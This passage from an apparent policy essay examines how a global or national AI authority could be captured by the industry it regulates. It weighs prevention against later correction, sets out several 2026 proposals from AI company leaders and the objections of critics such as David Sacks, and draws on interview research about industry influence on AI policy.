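Adding everything into one total hides whether a world enforcer still stops everyone, including its friends, from breaking the vital rules, and whether anyone could still remove the people who run it. These are the two things people most need to know about it. An enforcer that stopped every violation of those rules could still be a permanent tyranny if no one could remove its leaders.

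### The burden of proof in design

The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) describes a panel at which Steven Croley asked scholars of capture whether remedies should come before capture or after it. Either can work for an ordinary American rule. If a court strikes down a captured rule after two years, the public has lost only two years of better regulation. If a world enforcer is captured, there may be no chance to correct it, so its designers have to rely much more on prevention.

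The designers of the enforcer's charter therefore have to act on weaker evidence than a historian would need to conclude that capture had occurred. Suppose a flaw in the charter creates a 2 per cent chance of capture, and capture would cost 1,000. A safeguard that costs 1 and halves that chance would save 10 on average, so it is well worth having.

The same reasoning limits how much the shortage of proven cases of strong capture should reassure designers. That shortage is a good reason not to abolish the Food and Drug Administration, since Congress can correct a mistake about the agency later. It gives little support for creating a power that nobody could ever abolish. Anyone who proposes an irreversible authority should offer positive evidence that it would resist capture, and existing bodies can supply little of that evidence.

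It would also be unreasonable to demand proof that an enforcer could never be captured while a serious danger goes unaddressed. If the risk of catastrophe over the next century were 10 per cent without an enforcer and 2 per cent with one, and a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, an enforcer that added less than 8 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny would be worth creating. Someone who estimates that addition at anywhere from 1 to 20 points can't say which choice is better. A sensible response is to begin with an authority that states can still dismantle, and to give it more power only as they learn how it behaves. However, a weaker authority may fail to prevent the catastrophe.

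### AI proposals and the charge of capture

Capture has become a common accusation in arguments about AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that several industry leaders asked for limits on AI on 30 November 2026. Amodei's outline for an American law includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that the requirements are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses use.

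Sacks is describing entry-barrier capture, as Stigler meant it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it is too early to call this capture, because Congress hasn't passed a law that could have departed from the public interest. Amodei does have a motive. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But a motive isn't proof, and a wait between models might hold back the leader more than the companies behind it, or it might stop them from catching up.

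Sacks's point works much better as a warning about design. A company that spends billions can easily afford a $5 million audit, but the same bill would ruin one that has raised only $10 million. Congress could remove most of this barrier by applying the rules only to the largest models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

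Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That would leave less for industry to capture, since ordinary courts hear cases against every kind of company. But liability takes effect after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Sacks thinks the fears are exaggerated and told an interviewer that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). If he is right about the danger, liability may be enough. So his disagreement with Amodei is at least as much about how dangerous AI is as about capture.

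Other critics want regulation but don't want AI companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were closer to this view than to Sacks's. Most feared that industry would weaken regulation or prevent it. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against their competitors, and in one an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues caution that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate, and that some companies seem to make them out of self-interest.

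The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues recruited it partly through people they knew. It also predates most of the events in dispute. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed. Their 2026 paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describes the companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law.

Proposals for the whole world are less developed, and are calls for agreement more than designs for an authority. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass humans, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping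 its export controls. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

An authority that carried out the OpenAI proposal would have to judge whether a laboratory had proved its safeguards, and the laboratory would know far more about them than the authority did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, information gaps and concentrated resources make capture more likely, and that AI has all three. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies use their information advantage by withholding details of their models and training data, publicising favourable examples, and promoting their own measures of safety. One interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts were both outside the industry and uninterested in joining it.

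AI lobbying also gives reason to doubt that rival states would keep an enforcer honest. Interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe appeal to national interests to get gentler rules for local companies. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the European Union's AI Act. In Washington, companies argue that regulation would hand victory to China. A government that accepts such arguments would watch foreign laboratories closely and ask the enforcer to be lenient with its own.

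In 2024 none of the interviewees thought that companies were trying to influence how governments would structure an AI regulator. By the end of 2026 Amodei was proposing who should audit the laboratories and who should work inside them. Even if all his suggestions are good, the people designing an AI authority will now have to do it while the companies it would regulate lobby over its design.
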